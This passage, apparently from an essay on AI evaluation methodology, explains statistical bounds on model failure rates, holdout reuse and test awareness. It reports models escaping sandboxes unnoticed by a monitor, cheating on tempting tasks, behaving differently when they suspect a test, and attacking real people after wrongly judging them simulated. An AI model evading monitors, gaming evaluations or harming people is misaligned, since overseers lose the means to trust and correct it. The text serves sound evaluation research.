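Reviewers who write their own prompts have no probabilities to record, so a developer needs a separate random sample to measure the failure rate. Such a sample is informative even if it contains no failures. As in Angluin's random tests, a model with failure rate r passes n independent prompts with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% for n = 3,000 gives

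r = 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) ≈ 0.1%.

If a model doesn't fail on any of 3,000 randomly sampled examples, the developer can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.1%, because a model with a higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such samples. As a rule of thumb, the bound is 3/n when there are no failures in n examples. One failure among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

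The 0.1% bound still allows 1,000 failures in a million prompts. It also assumes that the people or programs checking the answers notice every failure. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 0.2%.

A reviewer who tries 3,000 prompts and finds no failures has not put an upper bound on the failure rate. Suppose 2% of deployment prompts are in a language the reviewer doesn't speak, and the model fails on all of them. The failure rate is then at least 2%, but the reviewer won't find those failures however long they search. By contrast, Redwood's final classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries in random test data, which puts its miss rate below about 0.26% with 95% confidence. Contractors needed 44 minutes on average to find an injury it missed, but that time can't be converted into a miss rate.

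Searching is still the better way to find very rare failures. If a model fails once in a million prompts, 3,000 random prompts have only a 0.3% chance of including a failure.

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares the two kinds of evidence on the company's own models. The random sample was replayed real conversations, and the alternative was challenging prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the random sample correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. The challenging prompts did so 54% of the time, little better than chance.

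The challenging prompts gave better estimates when the researchers used results from earlier models to learn how test scores related to real rates. Even then, the random sample gave the better estimate for six of nine kinds of forbidden content. This calibration resembles the single correction factor in OpenAI's fairness test and has the same weakness, since a new model may not fail in the same places as earlier ones.

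Random sampling can still give badly wrong estimates if other conditions differ from deployment. The simulation predicted that a misbehaviour called calculator hacking would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 responses, but the real figure was 35.2. The researchers attribute this 21-fold error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments. A larger sample does not reduce this kind of error, so a confidence bound does not cover it.

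Published rates can also leave out part of the sample. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models would break out of a restricted environment, called a sandbox, without alerting a monitor. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives a success rate of 45% for Claude Mythos 5.2 in the most weakly protected sandbox. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Counting every run lowers it to 0.36 × 45%, or about 16%. Both figures are useful, since the 45% measures ability and the 16% measures how often the model tries and succeeds in the test. The earlier models scored below 15%, but comparing escape rates across all runs would also require their refusal rates.

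### Kinds of failure still to be found

A list of failures can show whether a search is close to exhausted. Suppose reviewers have found 60 failures and sorted them into kinds, and 18 of the 60 are the only example of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, puts the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind at

18/60 = 30%.

The reason is that if we remove one of the 60 failures at random, there is a 30% chance that it is the only one of its kind, and so of a kind new to someone who had seen only the other 59. If the reviewers find their next failure the same way they found these, it should have about the same chance of being a new kind.

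That condition often fails, because reviewers change what they look for. After finding a counting error, they might collect twenty more, which lowers the estimate without bringing them closer to finding every kind of failure. A bonus for finding new kinds would raise the estimate. The estimate also depends on how finely people sort the failures. If "counting errors" is split into "errors in counting letters" and "errors in counting objects", a kind with two examples may become two kinds with one each.

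Even when the condition holds, the 30% describes only the reviewers' search. It would be the same whether the model failed on 5% of deployment prompts or on one in a million. It also excludes failures that these reviewers could never find, such as those that occur only when the model uses tools they haven't tried.

If the 60 failures came from a random sample of deployment instead, the next failure in deployment would have about a 30% chance of being of a new kind. A developer who fixed every known kind of failure should therefore expect failures to continue at about 30% of the original rate, even if all the fixes worked perfectly and caused no new problems.

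### Failures that served for training or for choosing fixes

Once a model has trained on an example it previously got wrong, a correct answer to that example is weak evidence of improvement, because the model may have memorised the label. Holding back some of the failures for testing helps only if they differ enough from the training examples. If a reviewer wrote twenty versions of the same chemistry question, a random split would put some in the training set and others in the test set. Splitting by kind of failure, or by reviewer, gives a stricter test.

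Testing on held-back failures also makes almost any new version look like an improvement. The old model scores zero on them because they are all examples it got wrong, but Bartolo and colleagues found that some failures disappeared when they retrained their models with a different random seed. A developer should therefore compare the fixed model with one retrained without the reviewer's examples.

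A developer who uses the same test to choose between many models can also underestimate the failure rate. Suppose 20 possible fixes all produce models that fail on 20% of prompts, and the developer tests each model on the same 100 prompts. If the models' failures are independent, the best model will typically fail on about 13 of the 100. The developer chooses that model and reports a failure rate of 13%, although the true rate is 20%. Choosing between models by their test scores has an effect similar to training on the test prompts, even though no model was trained on them.

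The problem can get worse when each result influences the next fix. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) studies how to reuse a holdout, a set of data kept back for testing. One of its approaches limits how much information the developer receives from the holdout.

A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose the holdout is a random sample of 3,000 deployment prompts, and the developer learns only whether each of 20 successive models passed or failed. There are 2²⁰ possible sequences of results, so the development process can lead to at most 2²⁰ final models. The holdout selects one of these, but it cannot create new ones. For any single model with a failure rate above r, the chance of no failures on the holdout is at most (1 − r)^3,000. The chance that any of the possible models gets through is therefore at most

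2²⁰ × (1 − r)^3,000.

Setting this equal to 5% gives r ≈ 0.56%. If the final model has no failures on the holdout, the developer can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 0.56%, compared with 0.1% for an unused holdout. Each pass-or-fail result adds only about 0.023 percentage points to this bound. The developer would learn more about the holdout from exact scores, and far more from reading the failed prompts.

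Another approach uses differential privacy, a way of adding random noise so that no single example has much influence on the result. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) had already applied it to this problem. Dwork and colleagues' algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which reveals very little about the holdout. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the holdout score with noise added.

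Thresholdout provably keeps its answers close to the true values with high probability. The holdout set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of questions, and roughly with the square root of the number of times the training and holdout scores disagree. This suits a developer whose training scores are usually accurate. A network that has memorised a reviewer's examples has almost no training loss, so the two scores would disagree nearly every time and soon reach the limit on disagreements.

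Both guarantees apply to the distribution the holdout came from. A developer who holds back a random part of the failures a reviewer chose can show that a fix works on the kind of failure that reviewer chooses, but can't use them to estimate the failure rate in deployment.

### Models that notice they are being tested

All the estimates so far assume that a model responds to a prompt the same way in a test as in deployment. Current models can often tell, or at least suspect, that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

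Considering the possibility is harmless if it doesn't affect behaviour. Suppose it does, and return to the 10,000 prompts, where the original model fails on 2% of ordinary prompts and 40% of tricky ones. If the model recognises half of the tricky prompts as tests and answers all of those correctly, it fails on only 20% of tricky prompts during testing. The weighted estimate is then

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%,

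while the rate in deployment is still 3.9%. The weights are exactly right, and more labels would only make the wrong answer more precise. One can also describe this as a failure of coverage. If the signs of a test are part of the input, deployment consists of inputs without those signs, and the test never includes any.

Evaluations can also overstate the failure rate. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared OpenAI's safety evaluations with similar situations in real use, on long tasks where agents had to decide how to respond to things like warnings and restrictions. All six models behaved worse in the evaluations, so these tests would have overstated the failure rate. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for improved its results, and giving it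 a false purpose made them worse.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment using a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Adding one sentence, which said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate fell from 57% to 53%. The results come from one task and peralice calls them very tentative, but they are compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's finding, because the sentence also hinted at what the test was measuring.

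A developer can't correct for test awareness with a standard factor, since even the direction of its effect varies. Anthropic's investigation found signs that awareness had influenced a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that this doesn't show how much the behaviour changed or whether it became better or worse.

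A model's suspicion that it is being tested is also a poor reason to dismiss its failure. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

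Good behaviour in tests deserves more caution. Suppose a model has no failures in 3,000 random test runs, but in 96% of them it considers that it might be in a test. If the developer counts only the other 120 runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 2.5%. Even that bound may be too low, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it, and the 120 runs may involve unusually easy prompts.

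More realistic tests reduce the problem. In OpenAI's simulated deployments, models suspected they were being tested about as often as in real use, and far less often than in traditional evaluations. The method is harder to apply to agents, because their tools depend on files and websites that may have changed since the original conversation. After release, a developer can check a random sample of real use, but any failures in it will already have happened.
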